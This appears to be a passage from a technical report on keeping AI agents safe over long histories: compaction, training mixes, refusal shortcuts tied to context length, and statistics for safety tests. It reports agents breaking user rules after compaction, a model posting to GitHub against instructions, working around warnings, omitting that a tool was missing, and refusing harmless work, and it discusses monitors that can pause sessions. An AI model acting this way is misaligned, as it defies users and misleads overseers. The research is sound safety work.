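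Their remedy, Memory Steering, changes the compressed vectors before the model reads them. The researchers measured the average shift in these vectors when a request is followed by a note saying it violates safety guidelines. They then added a multiple of that shift to the vectors of new requests, scaled by a classifier's estimate of how likely each vector was to carry unsafe intent. At the strongest setting, Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 57.5% of HarmBench requests, the same as without compression, and 81.2% of AdvBench requests, more than without compression. Refusals of safe requests stayed near zero, but rose substantially when the researchers left out the classifier. The remedy works only with a fixed number of vectors.

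The study tested older models and compressed the whole request, whereas an agent usually keeps the latest request as text. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much safety an agent would lose. But it shows that compressing a request can preserve its meaning and still stop the model from refusing it. Before training on shortened histories, a developer should check that they keep the facts and compare the agent's actions on the full and shortened versions.

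### Keeping scattered evidence of risk

A summary meant to help the agent continue its task may leave out small signs of danger spread across many steps. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE: Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression for Long-Horizon Agent Safety*, train a compressor to keep such signs. (It is unrelated to the TRACE method for crediting tool calls.)

The compressor reads the whole trajectory, followed by 16 learned query tokens. Its internal states at those 16 positions become a compact record of the evidence. A second model then reads both the full trajectory and this record, and estimates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. Training uses only a safe or unsafe label for each trajectory, so the compressor learns to keep information that helps predict the label, even if that information is useless for completing the task.

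This detector was 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning across all three main benchmarks and all four base models. On the LongSafety benchmark by Lu and colleagues, its safety rate fell from 79% to 76% as contexts grew longer, while the rate for a detector that updates a fixed-size memory at each step fell from 78% to 55%.

The method doesn't train an agent, and it saves no compute because both models read the full trajectory. A developer could still reuse its training signal, for example by rewarding a summariser of training histories when a detector reaches the same correct verdict from the summary as from the full trajectory.

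### Compaction does not reliably reset a persona

Some of a history's influence may also remain after it is shortened. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how long coding sessions change the way an assistant talks about itself. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language might say it has no preferences in a fresh conversation, but choose Python after hours of coding.

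The researchers copied 57 real sessions at many points, including just before and after 169 compactions, and asked a few such questions in each copy. A judge model scored how well the answers matched the usual assistant persona, from 0 to 3. The researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. On average, compaction changed the gap between the two scores by −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range they had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful change.

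The average gap was only 0.165 points, though, so a change of 0.08 would have removed about half of it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a full reset than against a partial one. Judges from different model families disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative.

Ding and colleagues found similar changes when they shuffled the real session or used text from an unrelated one. A few thousand tokens of real agent work might therefore be enough to train against this kind of change. But the study measured tone and stated preferences rather than safety, so a developer would need to check whether the agent's actions change in the same way.

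### When the deployed agent compacts its own history

Many deployed agents compact their histories to stay within a context limit. Shortened histories are the right training data for these agents, because the agents will also read shortened histories in deployment.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, show that the gains from training can disappear when training and use don't match. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash by reinforcement learning without compaction, which raised its success rate on a set of coding tasks from 47.3% to 52.5%. When they tested both models with compaction, the trained model scored 48.2% and the untrained model 50.5%.

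They also trained the larger GLM-4.5-Air and tested it both ways. The table gives success rates in percent on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified before the slash and Terminal-Bench 2.0 after it.

| Training | Tested with compaction | Tested with a full 160,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 / 21.3 | 59.5 / 20.6 |
| Full histories, up to 160,000 tokens | 62.8 / 23.2 | 64.0 / 22.1 |
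| Compacted histories | 66.4 / 26.2 | 61.8 / 24.2 |

Training on compacted histories worked best when the agent also used compaction during testing. When tested with full histories, agents trained this way did worse than agents trained on full histories on one benchmark and better on the other. These differences are small given that results varied by up to 2.8 points between test runs. They also measure coding success rather than safety.

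The compactor must also be the same in training as in use. In Chen's experiments, a GLM agent broke rules in 7% of runs when GLM wrote the summary and in 53% when DeepSeek wrote it. The share of summaries that kept the rule also fell from 88% to 23% when the length limit was cut from 300 words to 15. The timing of compaction should match too, since some agents compact only near their context limit and others at fixed intervals, as *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes. Training should also include repeated compactions, because Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

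If the agent writes its own summaries, every training update can change how it summarizes. The developer then needs to generate new summaries as training continues rather than reuse a fixed set.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trains an agent's summaries and later actions together. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name that inserts flawed reasoning.) Each time the history is compacted into a summary, the agent continues from that summary, while a copy with the full history computes its own probabilities for the same actions. Training rewards summaries that keep the two sets of probabilities close, and also adjusts the actions themselves. Compared with training on task reward alone, success rose by 4.6 percentage points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on coding tasks.

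Jiang and colleagues did not measure safety. If a summary omits a rule, their method would penalise it only if the omission changes the actions used for comparison. A rule about production data might make no difference until several compactions later. The full-history copy can also be unsafe, as GPT-5.5 sometimes was after long histories in the GHOST experiments.

### A mixed schedule

If an agent will read full histories in use, developers could reasonably train it mostly on short examples and regularly include full-length ones. Most short examples could keep the rules word for word and replace old tool results with markers, while some could have distant position numbers. If 10% of examples had 80,000 tokens and the rest had 4,000, the model would process about one-seventh as many tokens as if every example were full-length. The long examples would still account for about 69% of the tokens.

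At regular intervals, the developer would test the agent on held-out hazards, presenting each once with a short history and once with its full long history. If violations were more common after the long histories, the developer would raise the share of long examples. If they were equally common, the developer should change the safety data instead, because longer contexts would be unlikely to help. OPSDL's short contexts could supply training targets in the same schedule, but its student model still has to read the full document.

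The checks need enough runs to detect rare violations. Even 300 full-length runs without a violation would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate above about 1%. At 80,000 tokens each, those runs would require the model to read 24 million tokens, as many as in 6,000 short training examples. A developer could run smaller checks often to catch large failures, and run larger ones only on versions of the agent that might be released.

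## When the model learns to refuse because the context is long

Full-length training examples are expensive, so a developer may use them only for hazards that appear late in a task and use short examples for ordinary work. Context length then predicts whether the model should refuse, and the model can lower its loss by treating a long context as a sign of danger. After training, it may refuse harmless work just because the task has run for a long time.

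### How the share of hazards changes the decision

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that deletes files. Such commands appear at 80% of hazardous steps and 20% of harmless ones, so the command is four times as likely under a hazard. If p is the share of late steps that are hazardous, the probability of a hazard given the command is

4p / (4p + 1 − p).

If 90% of the long training cases are hazardous, the probability of a hazard given the command is about 97%. If only 1% of late steps in deployment are hazardous, it is about 4%. The command is equally strong evidence in both settings, but a model that has learned the training rate will greatly overestimate the danger in deployment.

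By the same arithmetic, a late training step without a deletion command still has a 69% chance of being hazardous, so a model that refuses whenever a hazard seems more likely than not would refuse at every late step, with or without the command. Out of 1,000 late steps in deployment, it would refuse at the 990 harmless ones as well as the 10 hazardous ones. It would still get a perfect score on a test that contained only late hazards.

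Stopping at a 4% risk can be reasonable if the possible harm is severe. If a violation is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the agent should stop when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%, so at 4% it should run the command. If a violation is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and the agent should stop or, better, check its permissions. A model that estimates the probability at 97% would stop in both cases.

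What matters is how many of the decisions covered by the loss are hazardous. Suppose a training set has 90 hazardous long trajectories and 10 harmless ones, and the loss mask leaves one trained action in each. Then 90% of the trained decisions are hazardous. If the developer also trains on one ordinary step from late in each hazardous trajectory, but before the hazard, the share falls to 90 in 190, or about 47%. This adds little compute.

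Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to associate long contexts with refusal if every late starting point comes just before a hazard. Consistency training works against this, but in experiments with suggested answers it made models ignore correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

### Other cues in constructed examples

If every hazard comes in the last step of a training trajectory, a guard model that reads whole trajectories can learn to flag last steps. An agent can't tell whether a step is the last, because it acts before any later text exists, but it can learn what last steps have in common, such as a release checklist or a position near step 180. It may then refuse harmless checklists and be more likely to miss hazards at step 60.

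Inserting a hazard into a recorded history can also leave signs of the edit. The timestamps may jump, the file paths may follow a different convention, or the inserted text may read as if someone else wrote it. An agent that learns to react to these signs could refuse when a user pastes in text from elsewhere, and could miss a real hazard that appears without them.

The filler can also reveal which examples are hazardous. If the harmless long examples come from real coding sessions and the hazardous ones are padded with encyclopaedia articles, the model learns to treat an encyclopaedia article as a reason to refuse.

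A developer can check for these cues before training the agent. They remove the hazardous step, and the matching step in each harmless example, then train a small classifier to tell the two kinds of history apart. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out examples, the remaining steps contain information about the label. Some of this information may be legitimate, such as a rule the user gave at step 2, so the developer has to find out what the classifier is using.

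### Harmless features that come to trigger refusals

Experiments on short prompts show that safety training can teach a model to refuse in response to harmless features of harmful examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a training set and removed only the harmful intent. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a cabinet legally and securely. They started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses. It refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% after training on a mixture of harmful requests and generic harmless ones. When the researchers reworded the requests to be less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

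Refusals also spread to prompts that don't resemble the harmful ones. With about 22,000 generic instructions as its harmless data, the trained model refused 95.8% of grade-school maths questions, up from none. With 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones instead, it refused 1.0%, but attacks on one benchmark succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% with the generic instructions. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, so the rates are approximate, but detection errors couldn't explain such a large difference in refusals. The model may have learned to refuse any text unlike its harmless training examples. If so, a model whose harmless examples were all short might also refuse when an agent's history is long.

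Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately created a shortcut. Their 256 harmful training requests each contained one of five words, such as "shoot" or "steal". Every target response explained why the request was dangerous, but only responses to requests containing one chosen word began with a stock refusal. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests about shooting, such as taking photographs, fell from 88% to 72%. That is a difference of only 8 requests out of 50, but the researchers repeated the experiment for each word, and every time the model trained to refuse on that word complied least with harmless requests containing it.

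A model can also learn to refuse because of how a prompt is written. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned only on adversarial harmful prompts. It then refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 20% to 22% before. Its refusals of plain harmless prompts rose less, from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. A control version of the fine-tuning raised refusals of the jailbreak-style prompts by only 8 to 10 points, so the harmful examples account for most of the increase.

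### Refusals that rise with context length

The clearest measurements of refusal rising with context length come from *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which gave five models a reference text about fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions with a false premise. One question states that a star is 500,000 kilometres wide and asks whether that is right, when the text gives 412,000. The correct response is to point out the error. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model declined to answer, by approximate context length in tokens. Three of the models could not take the two longest texts.

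| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

An inability to find the facts doesn't seem to explain all of this. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at least 98% of ordinary questions about the text correctly, but it declined 70.4% of the false-premise ones. The questions differed at each length, which could have distorted the trend, but refusals also rose on a fixed set of 20 questions that Eliav repeated at every length.

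These results do not show that safety training on long hazards taught the models to refuse. The questions were harmless, and the models usually declined by saying that the text didn't contain enough information. Eliav suggests that training which penalises confident mistakes may make models more likely to decline, but notes that the study's design can't separate this effect from a weakness in how the models process long text. Separating the two would require comparing a model with its version from before alignment training.

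Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful agent tasks more often as padding increased. They offer another explanation, which is that training may concentrate on short sequences, so long tasks differ from what the model was trained on. But refusal doesn't always increase with length. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, 15 models handled openly harmful requests safely 100% of the time without added context and 95%, on average, with 64,000 tokens.

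No published experiment seems to have varied the share of hazards among long training examples and then measured how often the model refuses harmless long tasks. The length shortcut is therefore a prediction, supported by the arithmetic and by similar shortcuts in short prompts. Models fine-tuned on the LongSafety training set did not seem to learn it, judging by their scores on ordinary long-document tasks. But many of the safe responses in that set answer the question, so length predicted refusal less strongly than it would in a set of agent tasks where the hazard always appears late and the agent always refuses.

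### How much over-refusal depends on the training data

Safety training can cause a lot of over-refusal even when context length plays no part. In the reasoning model described earlier, it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to as much as 41.2%. Over-refusal can also start early, so developers should measure it throughout training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of fine-tuning.

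*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) compares several training methods on Qwen3-8B. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse after fixed, very short reasoning. STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 examples in which a larger model reasons about a safety policy. Both lowered the rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench benchmark from 35.1% to 24.4%. But DirectRefusal raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, from 0.4% to 37.6%, while STAR-1 raised it only to 6.8%.

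ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, trains the model on its own reasoning. The model writes refusals to harmful prompts when instructed to refuse, and answers harmless prompts normally. The rate of harmful responses fell to 9.1%, and the model refused only 1.2% of XSTest prompts. The methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify what prevents over-refusal. It does show that safety on short prompts can improve a lot without much over-refusal.

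### Boundary-aware self-distillation

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) built on ThinkSafe to train a narrower rule. It trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The model learned to reproduce refusals it had written itself for harmful requests, and a separate loss term kept its output probabilities on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

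Training only on harmful requests raised refusals of political manipulation from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%, although those prompts were unrelated to political manipulation.

The researchers then wrote pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, on the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request asks how the Australian Border Force carried out a refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning the agency's enforcement of that policy as malicious. In one comparison, adding about 5,000 harmless requests from such pairs cut the refusal rate on the harmless requests in 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. The refusal rate on the harmful requests also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%, a modest loss of safety.

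The benefit was mostly limited to requests like those in the pairs. In another comparison at a later stage of training, similar pairs cut needless refusals on the held-out set from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. An agent may likewise need pairs for each kind of hazard, and pairs with short histories may do little to prevent refusals after long ones.

Training on varied harmless prompts may generalize more widely. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 requests from 44 categories that sound alarming but are harmless. Adding these requests raised the share of harmless prompts that got a useful answer from 65.5% to 99.2% on the researchers' own test and from 53.3% to 77.5% on the independent OR-Bench. The model's safety scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or improved.

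López-Ávila and colleagues also controlled the length of their harmful training requests, with targets ranging from 2–4 words to more than 15. The model trained on these requests refused more political manipulation in every length range than a model trained on requests of natural length, and the gap was largest for very short requests. However, the two training sets differed in other ways, and results from requests of a few dozen words are weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens.

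Controlling the length of only the harmful requests can also create a new cue. The researchers built a second dataset, on religion, but did not use it in any experiment. About 34% of its main harmful requests have more than 15 words, compared with 62% of the harmless requests written for pairs. A model trained on both groups of requests could learn that shorter requests are more dangerous.

### A crossed training set

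A developer can stop length from predicting the answer by including hazardous and harmless decisions in the same proportions at every depth. The table shows one possible mix for the cleanup example, counted in trained decisions.

| Decision | Correct action | Steps 5 to 20 | Steps 50 to 100 | Steps 150 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command would delete production data, and the user forbade that | Clean up staging only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
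| The command is the same, but the user allowed changes to both databases | Run the command as written | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The next step is an ordinary query or test, with no hazard so far | Continue | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The next step is ordinary and follows a hazard that the agent handled safely | Continue | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At every depth, one-third of the decisions are hazardous, so an agent can't use depth alone to tell which ones are. A real training set would need many kinds of hazard, because an agent could otherwise learn to recognise this one checklist. The hazardous and harmless versions of the command should share the same history, apart from the user's answer about permissions, so that any seam or unusual filler appears equally often with both answers.

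The ordinary steps after a hazard teach the agent to resume work. Without them, it might learn that a trajectory with one hazard is unsafe to continue. The later steps also keep the hazard from always coming last, which matters most when the same data trains a guard model.

The near-identical harmless commands make ambiguous evidence less decisive. Suppose again that a deletion command appears at 80% of hazardous steps and 20% of ordinary ones. If all 600 harmless decisions were ordinary steps, 240 hazards and 120 harmless decisions would involve deletion, so a deletion command would mean a 67% chance of a hazard. Replacing 300 of those ordinary steps with near-identical harmless commands raises the number of harmless deletions to 300 and lowers the chance to 44%. The agent then has more reason to look for the user's rule instead of relying on the command alone.

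Kim and Kim's results suggest that the wording of the targets matters too. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on responses that gave a stock refusal and then an explanation, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. Training on the explanations alone also raised compliance on one set of harmful requests from 2% to 6%. Explanations that named the requested action worked better than generic ones. For an agent, a target that begins with the user's rule about production data should be safer than one that always begins with an apology.

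Crossing the data makes the agent equally cautious at every depth, but it may still be too cautious at all of them. In the example, a deletion command means a 44% chance of a hazard in training, compared with 4% in deployment. Using 3,000 ordinary steps instead of 300 would lower the training figure to 22%. But only 8% of the trained decisions would then be hazardous, so the agent would get less practice at the decisions the training is meant to improve. Giving hazardous decisions extra weight in the loss would preserve more of that practice, but it would also push the agent back towards refusing.

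## Testing whether trained safety holds at greater lengths

Training an agent on hazards at several depths does not guarantee that it will behave safely at other depths. For example, an agent trained on hazards up to step 200 may still be unsafe at step 400. To find out, a developer has to test the agent on the same hazards before and after training, including some that occur later than any used in training.

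*Internalized Experience* (2026) shows that training on action sequences of a single length can have a narrow effect. Among models that each trained on one length, accuracy in one synthetic setting was 12.2 percentage points higher when the training and test lengths matched. The advantage was largest on short test sequences, so a safety test should also include hazards that occur earlier than those in training. The experiments did not measure safety.

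### Matching the hazards

In the cleanup example, the developer could place the release checklist at steps 10, 100, 200, 400 and 800, keeping the user's rule, the script and the command the same. Each hazard needs a matching harmless case in which the user has allowed changes to production. The test hazards should not appear in training. MiRL's tests on unseen prefixes met that condition but did not compare depths.

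Sorting existing tasks by length is a poor way to test how length affects safety. *AgentSys* (2026) groups attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark by the number of tool calls each task needs. Against an agent with no added defence, the attack success rate peaked at 9.22% on tasks with two calls, fell at three, and rose again at four. The tasks differ from group to group, so this pattern may have little to do with length.

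The content of the added history also matters. Gamage ran the same debugging conversation with no added text, with descriptions of 20 cloud tools, and with 20 neutral descriptions of similar length. In the two models tested on all three versions, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the loss of compliance. Across the wider set of models, failures rose with the number of tokens, but the number of turns made almost no difference. Developers should therefore record depth in both tokens and steps, and test more than one kind of history.

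The number of rules should also stay fixed as trajectories get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) finds that models follow instructions less accurately in longer conversations even with only one constraint, and that accuracy falls much more when users add several constraints over time.

Testing at one long length isn't enough, because a trend in behaviour can reverse as the context grows. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful tasks more often as padding grew to 200,000 tokens, but less often at 800,000 than at 200,000, while its ability to do the tasks kept falling.

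The comparison also needs a version of the agent trained with the same hazards placed after short histories. Without it, the developer can't tell whether an improvement at step 400 came from the long histories or from the safety examples. External safeguards should be off, or at least the same for every version. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that restores earlier rules and checks actions before they run, and it eliminated the GHOST events they had observed in GPT-5.5. With that safeguard on, the developer would learn little from a test about the model's training.

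### What to measure at each depth

The violation rate is the share of hazardous runs in which the agent breaks the rule. Over-refusal is the share of harmless twins in which it refuses permitted work. Task success is the share of runs in which it finishes the permitted work without a violation. Recall is the share of runs in which it can state the relevant rule correctly.

The violation rate alone can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, training cuts violations at step 800 from 12% of runs to 6%, but half of the trained agent's runs now stall before the cleanup command. Among the runs that reach the command, the violation rate is still 12%. Starting every run from a recorded history that ends just before the hazard avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the agent would have reached the hazard on its own.

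Some tasks cannot be completed safely, and an agent should stop and explain why when given one. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied long operations tasks of this kind and found that making agents more persistent raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. A developer should score such tasks separately, because a high completion rate on them indicates failure. The simulated user also has to behave the same way at every depth. In the same study, violations stayed high when the user was silent or approving, and returned to about their original level only when the user questioned each action.

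Tests should measure recall separately from compliance, because a model can remember a rule and still break it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models revise research proposals over several turns and asked them to restate the original constraints. When pressed to improve the proposal, most models broke a hard constraint in more than half of the runs even though they could restate it correctly. If an agent shows the same pattern at step 400, training its memory probably won't help much. Testers should ask the recall question after the agent has acted, since asking earlier would remind it of the rule.

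The choice of judge affects the results. GPT-5.4 gave lower adherence scores than Opus 4.6 to the same proposals, although Kruthof found the effect of pressure with both judges. Human raters found more violations than the model judge. If a program can't check for a violation, the developer should use the same judge at every depth, before and after training, and check a sample by hand.

### Reading the curves

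The figures in this table are invented. They show the percentage of runs with a violation before training and, for three possible outcomes, after training on hazards up to step 200.

| Step of the hazard | Before training | Uniform improvement | Slower decline | Gain confined to trained lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
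| 400 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 800 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

All three trained agents average 5% across the five depths, so an average would hide the differences. The useful quantity is the gain at each length,

G(L) = v_before(L) − v_after(L),

where v is the violation rate at length L.

If training improves safety uniformly, G is 3 points at every step. The agent is safer, but its violation rate still rises by 8 points between steps 10 and 800, so its safety holds up no better with length than before. If training slows the decline in safety, G grows from zero to 6 points, and the violation rate rises by only 2 points instead of 8. If the gain is confined to trained lengths, G reaches 6 points at step 200, drops to 1.5 at step 400 and disappears by step 800. Llama-3.1-8B's shrinking gain from the LongSafety training set may be a real example of this last pattern.

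The best outcome depends on how long the agent will run. The gain confined to trained lengths gives the lowest violation rates in the table for tasks of up to 200 steps, but no benefit for 800-step tasks. A developer who sees this pattern should add test depths between 200 and 400 steps to find where the protection ends.

The result can depend on whether the developer compares rates by difference or by ratio. If training halved every rate, the rise from step 10 to step 800 would shrink from 8 points to 4, which looks like a slower decline in safety. But the rate at step 800 would still be three times the rate at step 10, as it was before training. The developer should choose the measure before running the test and publish the underlying rates.

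A low starting violation rate causes a similar problem. If the agent almost never commits violations at step 10, training can't improve it there, and any gain at greater depths will look like a slower decline in safety.

### How many runs the test needs

Even if no run contains a violation, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

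p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Independent runs without a violation | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to each depth separately. Testing 300 runs at each of five depths takes 1,500 runs per version of the agent, and still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1% at step 800.

Showing that training changed the rate is a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

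n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Detecting a fall from 12% to 6% takes about 350 runs per version, and a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes this kind of calculation. It can also allow for two models finding the same items difficult, which usually reduces the number of runs needed.

Detecting a slower decline requires comparing the gain at two depths, which means measuring four rates, one for each version at each depth. In the invented example, the gain grows from zero at step 10 to 6 points at step 800. Detecting that growth would take about 520 runs for each rate, or roughly 2,100 in all.

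Published tests are often much smaller. Gamage used about 30 runs for each combination of model, condition and depth, and estimated the turn at which compliance falls to 50%. For Mistral Large 3 and the ban on bullet points, the estimate was turn 10.6, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 16.7. A 50% threshold would be far too lenient for a ban on deleting production data, and a stricter one would need more runs.

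### Why steps from one run are not independent tests

The 300 safe steps an agent takes in one run are not independent tests, because they share the same user, task, rules and earlier decisions. If the agent writes itself a clear note about production data at step 5, that note may keep it safe for the rest of the run. In another run it might not write the note, and one misunderstanding could then affect every later step.

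Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of observations in a cluster, here a run, and ρ is how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. Suppose ρ is 0.1. For 300 steps from one run, the design effect is about 31, so they carry about as much information as 10 independent observations. Ten runs of 30 steps would be worth about 77.

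Results from repeated runs of one scenario are also correlated. In the GHOST experiments, the published 95% interval for GPT-5.5's failure rate was about twice as wide as it would have been if the 515 matched pairs had been independent. That implies a design effect of nearly 4, so the pairs, which came from 103 scenarios, gave about as much information as 137 independent pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for clusters more than tripled standard errors on some data, and recommends publishing the number of clusters along with the number of questions.

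A standard remedy is to resample whole clusters when computing the interval, as *evalci* does. This doesn't work when there are no violations, because every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width. In that case, the developer should use the 3/n bound, where n is the number of independent runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's main models, reports a test of dots, always-on agents that use the model. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks, and no attack succeeded. If all 16,600 attack emails are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.02% per attack. If only the runs are treated as independent, up to about 3% of such 500-email runs could still contain a successful attack.

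### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its internal long-running model is the clearest report of training for safety over long runs. In one incident, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it followed a project's instructions and published them on GitHub.

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations. It argues that evaluations should match the tasks and run lengths of real use, and it found that improving on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment. This is evidence that the evaluations measured behaviour that matters in real use. A developer who also trains on the incidents should hold some back for testing, because the model may learn only the cases it was trained on.

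OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better on long rollouts, and it then stayed aligned for longer. The company didn't publish an effect size or the lengths it trained or tested on, so readers can't tell whether the training improved alignment uniformly, slowed its decline, or helped only at the trained lengths. Other safeguards changed at the same time, including a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session, and better tools for users to inspect long sessions. Safer behaviour after access resumed therefore can't be credited to the memory training alone.

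Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity. This tested the monitoring system, so it provides little evidence about the training.

The replayed model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments. Anyone using replays to test training should run the old and new versions several times each. If the old version misbehaves in 30% of replays, one clean replay of the new version is weak evidence that the training worked, since the old version would also give a clean replay 70% of the time. Ten clean replays out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because the old version would give that result only about 3% of the time.

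### Safety by length in a 2026 system card

Few developers publish safety results by trajectory length. In its tests of dots, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with simulated time budgets from four minutes to a year. The table shows how often, in percent, the model tried to work around a warning that prohibited an action, and how often it failed to tell the user that its search tool was unavailable.

| Time budget | Tried to work around a warning | Failed to mention the missing tool |
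|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 hours | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 15.0 | 2.5 |

Neither rate rises with the time budget, but the model can stop before using all of it. OpenAI cautions that the model spent less simulated time on tasks at the one-year setting, so the lower rate there may reflect reduced engagement. Plotting the rates against the number of steps or tokens the model used would be more informative.

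Another test gave the agent an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task, all in the same environment. The agent's permissions often changed between tasks without an announcement. Moderate violations of scope, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI observed no severe violations in either setting.

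Part of this rise could come from the agent having more chances to fail. If the flags cover every task, a constant risk per task that produces 8.6% over seven tasks would produce about 14% over twelve. The observed 19.7% is higher, which suggests that the risk per task also grew. But the longer runs contained more permission changes as well as more history, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

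OpenAI also tested how dots respond when permissions or the scope of a task change partway through. The dots passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. With only 17 such episodes, the true failure rate for explicit changes could still be as high as about 16%.

The system card's largest comparison has a design that would suit tests across different trajectory lengths. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce the final turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. At those rates, 3,000 tasks would have produced about two flags for Astra and four for Sol, too few to tell the models apart.

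A developer could run the same comparison on one model before and after training, and group the results by the length of the earlier conversation. Long and short conversations would still involve different tasks, but both versions would face the same ones, so comparing them at each length would be fair. The developer would also need to check whether the model suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.
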